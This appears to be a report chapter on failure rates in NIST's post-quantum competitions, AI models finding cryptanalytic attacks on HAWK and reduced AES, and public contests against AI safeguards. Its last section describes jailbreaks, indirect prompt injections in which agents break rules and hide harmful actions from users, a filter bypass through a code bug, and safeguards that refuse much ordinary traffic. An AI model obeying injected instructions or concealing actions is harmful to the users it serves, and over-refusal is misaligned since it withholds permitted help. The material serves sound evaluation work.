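Two dramatic examples don't give us a failure rate, but Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted how many of the 69 accepted submissions attackers had broken by 1 November 2023. He counts a submission as broken if its smallest version, as submitted in 2017, is known to be easier to break than AES-128. If the literature leaves doubt, he counts the submission as unbroken.

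| Group | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken after the first evaluation round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those, kept by NIST | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those, dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

(NIST's own figure for the third row is 26, because it counts merged submissions once and includes two redesigned schemes that Bernstein leaves out.)

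A quarter of the designs that survived a year of public attack fell in the next five years. Anyone who assumed that a design was at least 90 per cent likely to be safe after one clean evaluation round would have been far too confident.

The risk did not stay constant, however. According to the dates of the papers Bernstein cites, ten of the twelve late failures came by the end of 2020, and only Rainbow and SIKE came afterwards. This allows a rough calculation of the yearly rate:

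| Period | Unbroken at the start | Broken during the period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 to January 2019 | 69 | 21 | 28% |
| February 2019 to December 2020 | 48 | 10 | 11% |
| January 2021 to November 2023 | 38 | 2 | 2% |

Designs that had survived longer were less likely to be broken. But most of the 38 designs in the last row were no longer in the competition, and attackers may have stopped looking at them. Of the 15 that NIST kept in July 2020, two were broken in a little over three years, or about 4 per cent a year. That rate is more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust a design that people are still attacking.

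Several things could make these rates misleading.

**The sample is small, and the failures are not independent.** Seven attacks account for all twelve late failures. One paper broke four schemes based on the same kind of error-correcting code, and another broke two closely related schemes. If we count merged submissions once, as NIST did, the share of the submissions it kept that later failed falls from 36 to 29 per cent (7 of 24). We can learn very little from the later stages because they involve so few designs. Nobody had broken any of NIST's four selections by November 2023, but even if each had a 50 per cent chance of failing, all four would survive about one time in 16.

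**Designs counted as "broken" failed to very different degrees.** Six of the twelve late failures were fast attacks. The other six attacks would take an estimated 2^70 to 2^97 operations, and the upper end of that range is far beyond anyone's reach. Counting only the fast attacks lowers the late-failure rate from 25 to 12.5 per cent. Bernstein also assesses the original submissions, some of which the designers later repaired, and this can raise the count. But his rule for doubtful cases lowers it. He leaves out a severe attack on GeMSS, another of the 15 designs left in 2020, because it is unclear exactly how much computation it needs. If we include it, three of the 15 failed.

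**The mathematics was newer than in the earlier competitions.** Designers of block ciphers and hash functions could draw on decades of experience with similar designs, while some post-quantum candidates used ideas that few people had studied. This probably explains part of the difference from AES and SHA-3, but not all of it, because two of the late failures, BIG QUAKE and Round2, fell to a simple attack on how they used hash functions, not on their underlying mathematics.

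Every break in Bernstein's list uses ordinary computers, not quantum ones. He suggests that NIST's rules may have discouraged people from looking for quantum attacks. For almost all the submissions, the best known ordinary attack was closer to NIST's threshold than the best known quantum attack, so anyone hoping to announce a break had more reason to work on ordinary attacks. One group that found a faster method for lattices stated that it did not invalidate any claimed security category, even though its quantum version would have beaten earlier attacks. Years passed before anyone worked out the quantum version's cost in detail. The absence of successful attacks is evidence only about the kinds of attack that people had a reason to try.

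By Bernstein's count, NIST seems to have chosen worse than chance. It kept 10 of the 12 designs that later fell, but only 18 of the 36 that did not. He calculates that a random choice would have less than a 1 per cent chance of doing so badly. He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast designs and that fast designs may be less secure. Alternatively, NIST's choices may have attracted more attackers, who then found more of their flaws.

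The statistical evidence that NIST chose badly is weaker than it looks, and the charge remains unproven. A more common test takes the 12 failures as given and calculates the probability that 28 designs chosen at random would include at least ten of them. That probability is about 4 per cent, or about 12 per cent if merged submissions count once. Bernstein warns that related failures make his own calculation unreliable. He also has a stake, since NIST rejected his NTRU Prime, although it selected SPHINCS+, which he helped to design. His list of breaks is public and each entry can be checked, so the overall failure rates do not depend on trusting him.

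His complaint about NIST's records is harder to dismiss. NIST's report on the first evaluation round describes the features of the designs NIST kept, but not how much weight NIST gave each feature or why it dropped the other designs. Without that information, outsiders can't tell which of his explanations is right.

### NIST's answer and the case for several families

NIST regards breaks as part of the process. In a message asking for more attacks, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (Liu, 2025), it said that cryptanalysis had helped it choose which schemes to standardise and correct mistakes in those it chose. On this view, a competition exists to remove weak designs before people depend on them, and a long list of broken candidates shows that attackers did their job. Rainbow fits this account because it had few users, which, according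 to SandboxAQ's *Recent Updates in PQC and Why We Should Learn to Love Cryptanalysis*, included one cryptocurrency and an experimental version of a networking program.

That is a good reason to hold a competition, but it doesn't help NIST decide when to stop, because no deadline can guarantee that the next such attack will come in time. Beullens published his attack a little over four months before NIST announced its selections. If he had needed another year, Rainbow might have been a standard by then, although its shrinking security margin would have counted against it. SIKE was further from approval, since NIST had asked for another evaluation round before deciding.

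NIST therefore also hedges by choosing designs from different branches of mathematics. When it selected AES, it named one winner and no backup. This time its selections rest on three kinds of problem:

| Selection | Purpose | What its security rests on |
|---|---|---|
| **Kyber** | Key establishment | Lattices |
| **Dilithium** | Signatures | Lattices |
| **FALCON** | Signatures | Lattices, of a different type |
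| **SPHINCS+** | Signatures | Hash functions |
| **HQC** | Key establishment | Error-correcting codes |

Three of the five still depend on lattices, and SPHINCS+ has large, slow signatures. In September 2022 NIST opened a further call for signature schemes, mainly to find some that do not depend on structured lattices, as Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round* explains. NIST accepted 40 candidates in 2023 and cut them to 14 in October 2024. In May 2026, after 18 months of further evaluation, it kept nine:

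| Type | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Relatives of Oil and Vinegar | MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA, UOV |
| Proofs that the signer knows a secret, without revealing it | FAEST, MQOM, SDitH |
| Lattices | HAWK |
| Isogenies | SQIsign |

HAWK's designers withdrew it in July after an AI model found an attack, leaving eight candidates in the third round. The round should take about two years, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

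NIST learned from the 2022 attacks but did not rule out the families of the schemes they broke. Four of the nine candidates on the list belong to the same broad family as Rainbow, and one belongs to the same family as SIKE. Keeping them is reasonable because the two attacks exploited features that these designs lack. But NIST is cautious about them. In its report, it wrote of the Oil and Vinegar group that it is "unlikely to standardize them without a further round of evaluation", aDpassage John Mattsson quoted in reply to NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). NIST also named the "relatively novel security assumptions" of HAWK and SQIsign as a primary challenge. Mattsson inferred that only the three proof-based schemes had a realistic chance of approval after the next stage.

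This kind of variety can make it much less likely that every family fails. For example, if two families each have a 10 per cent chance of failing within some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is only 1 per cent. But a second standard protects nobody until products switch to it, which can take years. It also does nothing for messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, which become readable as soon as the first family fails.

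Using two schemes together avoids this delay. A browser and a server can set up one key with Kyber and another with an older elliptic-curve method, then combine them so that an attacker has to break both. The older method would not stop a quantum computer, but it would protect the connection if somebody found a non-quantum attack on Kyber or a bug in its software. Bernstein compares this to wearing a seatbelt and says it adds almost no overhead. In June 2026 he was opposing a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols, to endorse connections that use Kyber alone. He quotes a supporter of using Kyber alone who thought the risk was not severe because no known attack on Kyber's structure did better than general lattice attacks. After Rainbow and SIKE, the absence of a known attack seems a weak reason to give up a second layer that adds so little overhead.

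### Attacks need testing too

An open process also has to deal with claims of attacks that are wrong or exaggerated. According to Bernstein, NIST itself announced an attack on the signature scheme pqNTRUSign in which the attacker chooses the messages to be signed, then later admitted that it had no concrete attack. At least one public list of broken candidates appears to have relied on the original announcement.

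An attack is easiest to check when anyone can run it. Researchers who ran Castryck and Decru's program could confirm within a day that SIKE was broken. Attacks on lattice schemes are harder to judge, because they are far too large to run or need a quantum computer that does not exist.

MATZOV, the Israeli military unit whose attack on Kyber-512 caused so much argument, could have kept its work secret. It had audited several leading candidates and found improved attacks that, by its estimate, brought Kyber, Saber and Dilithium below their required security. After consulting with NIST for several months, it published the details in April 2022, along with ideas for further research.

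Daniel Apon, a cryptographer who had worked at NIST, replied in *Improved Dual Lattice Attack* in less than half an hour, asking whether MATZOV had taken memory into account. A few days later he calculated that storing a list of 2^90 lattice vectors on a type of memory chip that Intel had described in 2015 would take a flat square of chips 42 per cent as wide as the Earth. Bernstein answered that newer chips were much smaller and that the attack might need a much shorter list. He also objected that people discounted attacks on some candidates for needing impossible amounts of hardware but overlooked the same problem in attacks on others.

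Years after MATZOV published its attack on Kyber, cryptographers were still revising their estimates of how much computation it needed. But because the method was public, they were at least arguing about the same algorithm. If an intelligence agency had only announced that Kyber was weak, outsiders would have had to guess whether to believe it.

Two more ambitious claims turned out to be wrong. On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a 63-page paper describing a fast quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. If correct, the algorithm would have broken most lattice-based methods for computing on encrypted data and come much closer to threatening NIST's selections. Eight days later Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found the same mistake. According to Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, the first eight of the algorithm's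 nine steps prepared a quantum state. The last step required that state to repeat at regular intervals, but it did not.

Cryptographers disagreed about what to make of this. Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of the RSA cryptosystem, thought the episode showed how much remained to be discovered about quantum attacks on lattices. Craig Gentry, who invented the first scheme for arbitrary computation on encrypted data, replied in effect that an attack that doesn't work changes nothing. Gentry is right that the security estimate should stay where it was. But Shamir's point affects how much confidence to place in that estimate, because experts have not fully explored a field if they need a week to find the flaw in a result that would have been devastating.

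The second claim came from Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s helped inspire the quantum algorithm that threatens RSA. In the summer of 2026 he posted a draft of a fast quantum method for the dihedral coset problem, which earlier researchers had linked to lattices. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) records the checking almost day by day. Bernstein, Apon, Jaques and others worked through the proof with Simon in an online group. On 9 August Apon published a paper identifying a missing theorem, and the next day he said that a main step was false. Simon defended that step in a revised draft on 11 August, and Apon produced a counterexample the same night.

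A gap in a proof does not show that an algorithm fails, because someone may find a better proof. On 15 August the same article reported a stronger result by Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry. They noticed that after its third step the algorithm used only about the first third of each label it had measured. They proved that any method of the same general type that discards that much information must either give wrong answers or take exponential time. They also released a version of the proof that a computer can check. Simon's draft had cited Ragavan as a source for one of its conclusions.

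If Simon had been right, the lattice-based schemes Kyber and Dilithium would have been exposed. So would FrodoKEM, which some experts recommend as the cautious choice because its lattices have no special structure. The claim applied most directly to lattices of that kind. HQC and SPHINCS+, which belong to other families, would have been unaffected. Simon posted another revision on 8 October, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have not withdrawn their proof.

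## AI models as cryptanalysts: HAWK, reduced AES and lattices

Before 2026, NIST relied on academics and rival designers to attack its candidates, and it rarely had enough of them. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two attacks that one of its models had developed with little human help. One weakened HAWK, which was then in the third round of the signature competition, and the other improved on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES. In November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems closely related to those behind Kyber and Dilithium, now standardized as ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

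### The symmetry in HAWK's lattice

*On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) lists HAWK's attractions as fast signing, whole-number arithmetic and 555-byte signatures. HAWK's lattice is as regular as graph paper, though it has 1,024 dimensions in HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use. The public key describes this grid by a set of long, slanted steps, and gives only their lengths and the angles between them. The private key shows how the steps line up with the grid's axes, and anyone who can find those axes can forge signatures.

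The usual attack breaks this task into many smaller searches for short vectors. HAWK's designers estimated that attacking HAWK-512 this way would require searches in 452 dimensions. In 2025 Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles showed that an attacker who knew a hidden symmetry of the lattice could work in a lattice half the size. Nobody knew how to find such a symmetry, so HAWK seemed safe.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not generally released, found one. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out the attack, which works roughly like this:

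1. HAWK's private key consists of lists of whole numbers. Imagine reversing the sign of every second number in each list.
2. The attacker cannot see either version of the key. But a matrix that converts one into the other satisfies linear equations, and the attacker can write these down from the public key alone.
3. The whole-number solutions form a new lattice with half as many dimensions, and the matrix is one of its shortest vectors. For HAWK-512 there are 514 of these. An existing algorithm finds them through searches in only 257 dimensions.
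4. A simple odd-or-even test picks out the right vector. This gives the missing symmetry, and the 2025 method turns it into a key that signs as well as the original.

Earlier attacks of this kind had all used a different operation on the key, complex conjugation, which produces a larger lattice.

| Version | Dimensions per search | Estimated work to recover a key |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (for practice) | 211 → 129 | 2^64 → 2^38 |
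| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2^150 → 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2^288 → 2^182 |

The work for the two larger versions is measured in gates, and Anthropic gave those figures on NIST's forum, according to The Hacker News (2026). The HAWK-256 figures use a different measure, so they cannot be compared with the others.

HAWK-512 was supposed to be as strong as AES-128, for which NIST's threshold is 2^143 gates. Straznickas and Weis proved an upper limit of 2^108 for attacking it, which is about 34 billion times lower. This is a break, though not a practical attack. Using the less cautious methods of HAWK's own designers, they estimated about 2^81.

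Anthropic's program recovered working keys for two public keys of HAWK-256, the practice version of HAWK. It should take about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Anyone can check a recovered key by signing a message with it and verifying the signature with HAWK's own software. *Beyond LWE* (2026) points out that the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure HAWK uses for efficiency. The attack does not carry over to FALCON.

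Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the effort took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing at the company's commercial prices. The one researcher supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, another found out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

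### From private warning to withdrawal

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. They reviewed it and pointed out where it relied on other people's ideas. Straznickas and Weis say this reliance is harder to track in AI-assisted work. On 28 July Anthropic published the attack on its website and on NIST's public mailing list at the same time.

The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They had confirmed that the attack roughly halved the size of the searches, and The Hacker News reports that they think straightforward repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive. Larger parameters would also have removed Rainbow's only advantage.

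While the warning was private, other researchers were working on a less promising attack. On 25 June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method that would have broken HAWK in polynomial time if four assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days testing it with help from two commercial AI models. The method succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a tiny version of HAWK and in none of 51 attempts on a version twice that size. Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption and published the finding on 5 July.

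If Anthropic's attack had been public in June, these people could have spent their time improving it. The loss was small, because nobody relied on HAWK and the attack stayed unpublished for only weeks.

### Seven rounds of AES

Mythos Preview's attack on AES-128 reaches seven of the cipher's ten rounds, as earlier attacks did, but takes less computation. It is a meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker fills an enormous table with possible states from the middle of the cipher, then works inwards from a message and its encryption to look for a match.

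One stage of the best earlier attack of this type looked up 256 possible values in turn. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but the model also found other savings. Overall, the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures running time.

The attacker still needs the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages under a single key, or about 6.5 × 10^23 gigabytes of text. The attacker's computation takes about 2^89 operations, according to Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University. The victim's machine would therefore have to do about 65,000 times as much work as the attacker, and the new method does not reduce the victim's work.

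At first the model made no serious attempt, reporting that there was nothing easy to find in AES, the world's most studied block cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to think such problems are impossible and so don't try, and later rejected the model's proposal to switch to another cipher. The model found the main idea for the attack after three days of work on the seven-round version of AES. It had produced about a billion tokens (pieces of words) by the time it had refined the attack.

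### Checking takes longer than finding

Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was right. Nobody can run the attack, so they had to check the argument. Their code recovers complete keys only from a small AES-like cipher with a 24-bit key. For AES itself, the code measures parts of the attack separately, and Anthropic calculates the total from those measurements.

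A later attack on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, was much easier to trust because the researchers only had to choose a random key and see whether the program recovered it. Mythos Preview found the attack, which works on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds, uses fewer than 2^30 messages and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best published attack on 13 rounds needs 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 work.

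Green argued the day after the July release that checking results had become the bottleneck. In his experience, models produce some real results and many more that look real but are misleading, so they take up more of an expert's attention than before. A working program quickly confirms that a result is real. A computer-checked proof helps when there is no program to run, but an expert still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Peer review was already struggling to check proofs. Saarinen describes 80-page papers with 50 pages of proofs that conference reviewers were not required to read.

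AI models can also help check results, as Saarinen's two-day test of the June attack on HAWK shows. But confirming an argument requires checking every step, while refuting it requires finding only one false step, so models may speed up checking more for wrong results than for right ones.

### CryptanalysisBench

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by counting only attacks that run. Researchers at Anthropic and several universities built the benchmark, which has 191 tasks. Most use old candidates from the AES, SHA-3 and post-quantum competitions, and from a smaller NIST competition for ciphers suited to small devices.

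The AI model gets a design's source code and has two hours to submit a program that attacks the design without further help. A separate machine holds the secret key and answers only requests the threat model allows, such as decrypting chosen messages. The organisers then run the program against fresh keys. If the task is to tell two cases apart, the program must succeed in at least 17 of 20 trials. Random guessing would achieve this about once in a thousand attempts.

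Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of the designs. Fluri and colleagues found such attacks on almost none of the other 142, so they also made three weakened versions of most designs. They aimed for attacks to take about 2^30 to 2^40 operations on the easy version and up to 2^80 on the hard one.

| Model | Known practical attack | Weakened, easy | Weakened, medium | Weakened, hard | Full strength |
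|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.2** | 65% | 14% | 9% | 9% | 4% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 73% | 22% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 76% | 17% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 76% | 19% | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| **Claude Mythos 5** | 86% | 36% | 24% | 17% | 9% |
| **Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours** | 96% | 49% | 31% | 23% | 16% |

In two hours the five models broke 14 full-strength schemes between them, but only two of these, SpoC and KINDI, had flawed designs. Ten of the others fell to bugs in the designers' reference code and two to gaps in the specification, so the last column is less alarming than it looks.

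SpoC encrypts and authenticates messages. When there is nothing to encrypt or authenticate, one version skips the first scrambling step. An attacker who makes two requests, one of them with an empty message, can work out the cipher's internal state and then reverse the scrambling to recover the 128-bit key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 discovered this independently. KINDI's designers had left out a standard safety check to save time, and published a proof that it was unnecessary. Mythos 5 exploited an error in the proof to recover the secret key. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of either flaw.

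The first column partly tests memory, because descriptions of the attacks may have been in the models' training data. As a control, Fluri and colleagues used a signature scheme called AIMer, whose best attack appeared after the models' training data ended. None of the models rediscovered that attack, though some found simpler ones that needed at least twice as much data.

More time helped mainly with programming. In most of the tasks that Mythos 5 solved only when given 16 hours, it had already found the weakness in the two-hour run. For instance, it broke SIKE after 8.9 hours using the published method.

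### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices written by unreleased Claude models. The most prominent proves that a quantum computer can solve certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that the release included computer-checked proofs of 132 main statements. As Green had warned, readers still have to judge whether the formal statements match the papers.

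A structured lattice consists of repeating blocks of some size *n*. The work the new algorithm needs to break such a lattice grows like *n* to the power of a constant times log *n*. When *n* is very large, this is far slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected.

But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks. At that size, the constant matters more than the rate of growth, and the proof establishes only the rate of growth. The formula would give 2^64 operations if the constant were 1 and 2^1024 if it were 16.

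The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), 21 cryptographers serving in a personal capacity, made the first estimate of how much computation the attack needs. Several members had received the results on 16 November. They used AI models to optimise the attack and calculate the number of operations, and found that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The best attacks already known need vastly fewer operations and are still infeasible. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) therefore concludes that there is no practical threat and that organisations should continue moving to post-quantum cryptography.

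CIRG expects the attack to improve. It recommends using the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes from different branches of mathematics. It also urges NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are slower. Anthropic said it now had less confidence in structured lattices over the long term. It had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them.

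This assessment came from outside NIST's procedure. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee and co-author of the HAWK attack, announced the review group but said it was independent of the company. The group's website did not say how it would choose incidents or whether it had any formal authority. As of 1 December, NIST had still made no statement, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). Ryan expected the implications to take weeks or months to sort out.

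CIRG's members had about two weeks, less time than the five Skipjack reviewers had. More importantly, unlike in the Skipjack review, the papers and proofs were public the same day the verdict came out, because Anthropic published them, so anyone who doubts the verdict can redo the work.

### What past survival is worth

HAWK had survived two years of public review before a model broke it with 60 hours of work. One explanation, supported by strong evidence, is that the review was less thorough than people believed. Saarinen observes that HAWK's own team already knew most of the ideas behind the attack. In the report that advanced HAWK, NIST had asked for more analysis of the relevant problem, though it noted that earlier techniques did not seem to apply to HAWK's number system.

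Human researchers were not far behind, though. Cong Ling, a co-author of the June attack, told NIST's forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". But he added that at a conference earlier in 2026, his group had already presented another way to reduce the problem's dimension.

Anthropic's more reassuring explanation is that the attack on HAWK was "cryptography research working as intended". This is a fair defence of the competition, since NIST takes the same view of earlier breaks and HAWK was still about two years from a decision. It is less reassuring about the standards NIST has already approved, because they were evaluated when all the serious attackers were human. If nobody had found the attack for another three years, HAWK might have become one of those standards.

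The failure rates of earlier post-quantum candidates have the same limitation, because they measure how designs held up against human attackers and are weak evidence of how the survivors will do against stronger ones. A claim that a design has survived attack now needs to specify which models attacked it and with how much compute.

Some designs have begun to build such a record. A model spent a billion tokens on AES without extending the attack by another round, and Anthropic reported no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice scheme. Both results are more informative than another year without new attacks in the academic journals. How much more depends on the effort behind them. This matters especially for AES, where the model would have given up early if nobody had pushed it. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they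 spent on each. If companies publish only their successes, readers can't tell whether a design withstood their attacks or was never attacked.

### Who can use the strongest attackers

NIST's competitions are open to everyone, but the best attacker may now be a model that few people can use. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work. They could use Mythos 5 only because they were collaborating with Anthropic. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, broke 32 of the 49 designs with known practical attacks, while Mythos 5 broke 42. The gap was wider for new attacks. Among the other 142 designs, GLM-5.2 broke at least one version of 24, and Mythos 5 broke at least one version of 61.

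People with ordinary access can still do original work. Saarinen used AI to find a new attack that solved five public challenges based on McEliece, an old code-based encryption scheme. The challenge rated most difficult took about six minutes on a laptop. The prizes, worth $50,000 in total, had expired two years earlier. He wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography, and compares the restrictions on closed ones to the American government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s. Open models would let designers test their own schemes before submitting them. They would also help people look for weaknesses in systems already in use, which is a reason for the restrictions.

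Unequal access also makes it harder to compare candidates, as uneven attention did in the SHA-3 competition. The eight remaining signature candidates may be stronger than HAWK, or perhaps nobody has yet spent $100,000 using a leading model to attack them. Doing so for all eight would cost about $800,000, and people would need time to check the results.

AI companies also decide what the public learns, as IBM and the NSA once did with differential cryptanalysis. Anthropic published its attack on HAWK within weeks of telling the designers, but in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of weaknesses in cryptography already in use.

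## Opening AI safeguards to public attack

Since 2024, companies have let outsiders compete for money to defeat the safeguards on their AI models, in contests that use several steps from NIST's competitions. NIST plays a small part through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse one of the contests. Unlike the AES competition, none of the contests described here produced an unbroken design that everybody could adopt.

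### The contests and their results

A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request so that a model gives help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most or all of the dangerous questions in a field, so anyone who has one can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as sending messages or editing files) follows them while working for someone else.

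Gray Swan, a security company, and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes its 44 simulated jobs for AI agents, each with rules that participants tried to make the agent break. In a later contest, participants could use only hidden instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that in most scenarios the agent also had to conceal its actions from its user.

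Anthropic tested Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that read users' questions and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme that offered outsiders payment for finding flaws and selected 405 people from 800 applicants. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) covers a week-long public demonstration.

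| | Participants | Effort | Prize money | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gray Swan, agents** | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 | The agent violates a stated rule | Over 62,000 successes, against all 22 models |
| **Gray Swan, hidden instructions** | 464 | 271,588 attempts | $40,000 | The agent takes a chosen harmful action, usually without revealing it | 8,648 successes, against all 13 models |
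| **Anthropic, bounty** | About 183 active | About 4,700 hours, 113 reports | $95,000 paid | One jailbreak answers all ten questions | None |
| **Anthropic, demonstration** | 339 | Over 300,000 chats, about 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid | Detailed answers to all eight questions | Four full passes, one with a universal jailbreak |

OpenAI has run bounties for biological risks since July 2025. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the first person to get answers to ten questions with a single prompt would win $25,000, and the first team to do it with several prompts would win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) raised the top reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent and private, and everyone it accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The Skipjack reviewers also worked in secrecy, but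 they published a verdict. OpenAI's July announcement doesn't give the number of participants, attempts or successes for the earlier bounties, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards held or OpenAI paid out.

### Stating what counts as success

Participants in Gray Swan's agent contest succeeded tens of thousands of times and those in Anthropic's bounty almost never did, largely because the two organisers defined success differently. In Gray Swan's contest, a participant only had to get an agent to break one rule once. Anthropic required a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

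Sharma and colleagues defined "detailed" numerically. They had a version of the model without safeguards answer each question, and listed the key points in its answers. Another model then counted how many of those points appeared in each answer a participant obtained. An answer passed if its score was at least half the unguarded model's average. Like NIST's security categories, this gave everyone a fixed threshold to argue about, but it was defined only by how much information an attacker must get. NIST defines its thresholds by how much work an attack must take.

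Sharma and colleagues found that participants' best reports mostly exploited the grading instead of getting past the filters, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores indicated. Four reports answered the hardest of the ten questions and more than 30 answered the easiest, so an organiser could also make a safeguard look strong or weak by choosing different questions.

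Automated graders also make mistakes. In the public demonstration, Anthropic's grader refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions overall and about 10 per cent on one question. Anthropic later regraded two participants who had stopped one question short of a full pass. In the 2025 agent contest, automated judges graded submissions first, and participants could appeal to experts at the British and American government institutes. The institutes did not sell any of the models, so participants had access to an independent judge, as entrants in NIST's competitions did.

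The organisers mostly followed NIST in giving attackers advantages. Sharma and colleagues told participants how the safeguard was built, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle. In Gray Swan's second contest, attackers could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their hidden instructions, which real attackers seldom can. In the demonstration, participants learned from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to follow the answer's instructions to find out.

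One report in the bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the participant had benefited from a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the filter, much as nobody counted the buffer overflow in Keccak's reference code against Keccak's design. But an organiser who wants to know whether users can get dangerous help should count such errors, because a real attacker would get the text whether the fault was in the filter or in the code around it.

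A safeguard's security also means little unless we know how many harmless requests it refuses, because a filter that blocks everything is perfectly secure but useless. The filters that withstood the bounty would have refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's public chat service. Publishing the share of harmless requests that a safeguard refuses next to the attack results would be the equivalent of NIST's secondary criteria, such as speed.

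### Attackers, prizes and permission

AI contests attract attackers mostly with prize money, whereas NIST relied on rival designers and on academics who wanted to publish. The rules for awarding prizes influence what attackers look for. Gray Swan paid for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first to break a model, which rewards reusing an attack that works. Dziemian and colleagues found that one participant had written a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

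A few skilled people account for much of what these contests find, and such people may be getting scarcer. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan's October 2026 contest offered $300,000 in prize money, more than seven times as much as the earlier contest on hidden instructions.

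Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored those prizes, so companies are paying for attacks on their own products. Hiding the models' identities can help prevent favouritism among attackers. In the earlier contest on hidden instructions, each participant saw the models under random names, and most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, so attention was spread far more evenly than in the SHA-3 competition.

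AI testers also need permission, which cryptographers rarely need. Anyone can attack a published cipher on their own computer, but someone testing a commercial model has to send requests to the company's servers under its terms of use. Because an honest test can look like misuse, the tester could lose their account or face a legal claim. A company can reduce this risk by offering a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly.

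Contests give participants some of this protection by inviting the attacks. Anthropic asked people in its demonstration to follow its disclosure policy, and OpenAI admits applicants to its bounty one by one. But this permission covers only the people, questions and dates the company chooses. A broader safe harbour would be closer to the openness of NIST's competitions, although it would also give people who intend harm an excuse when a company catches them.

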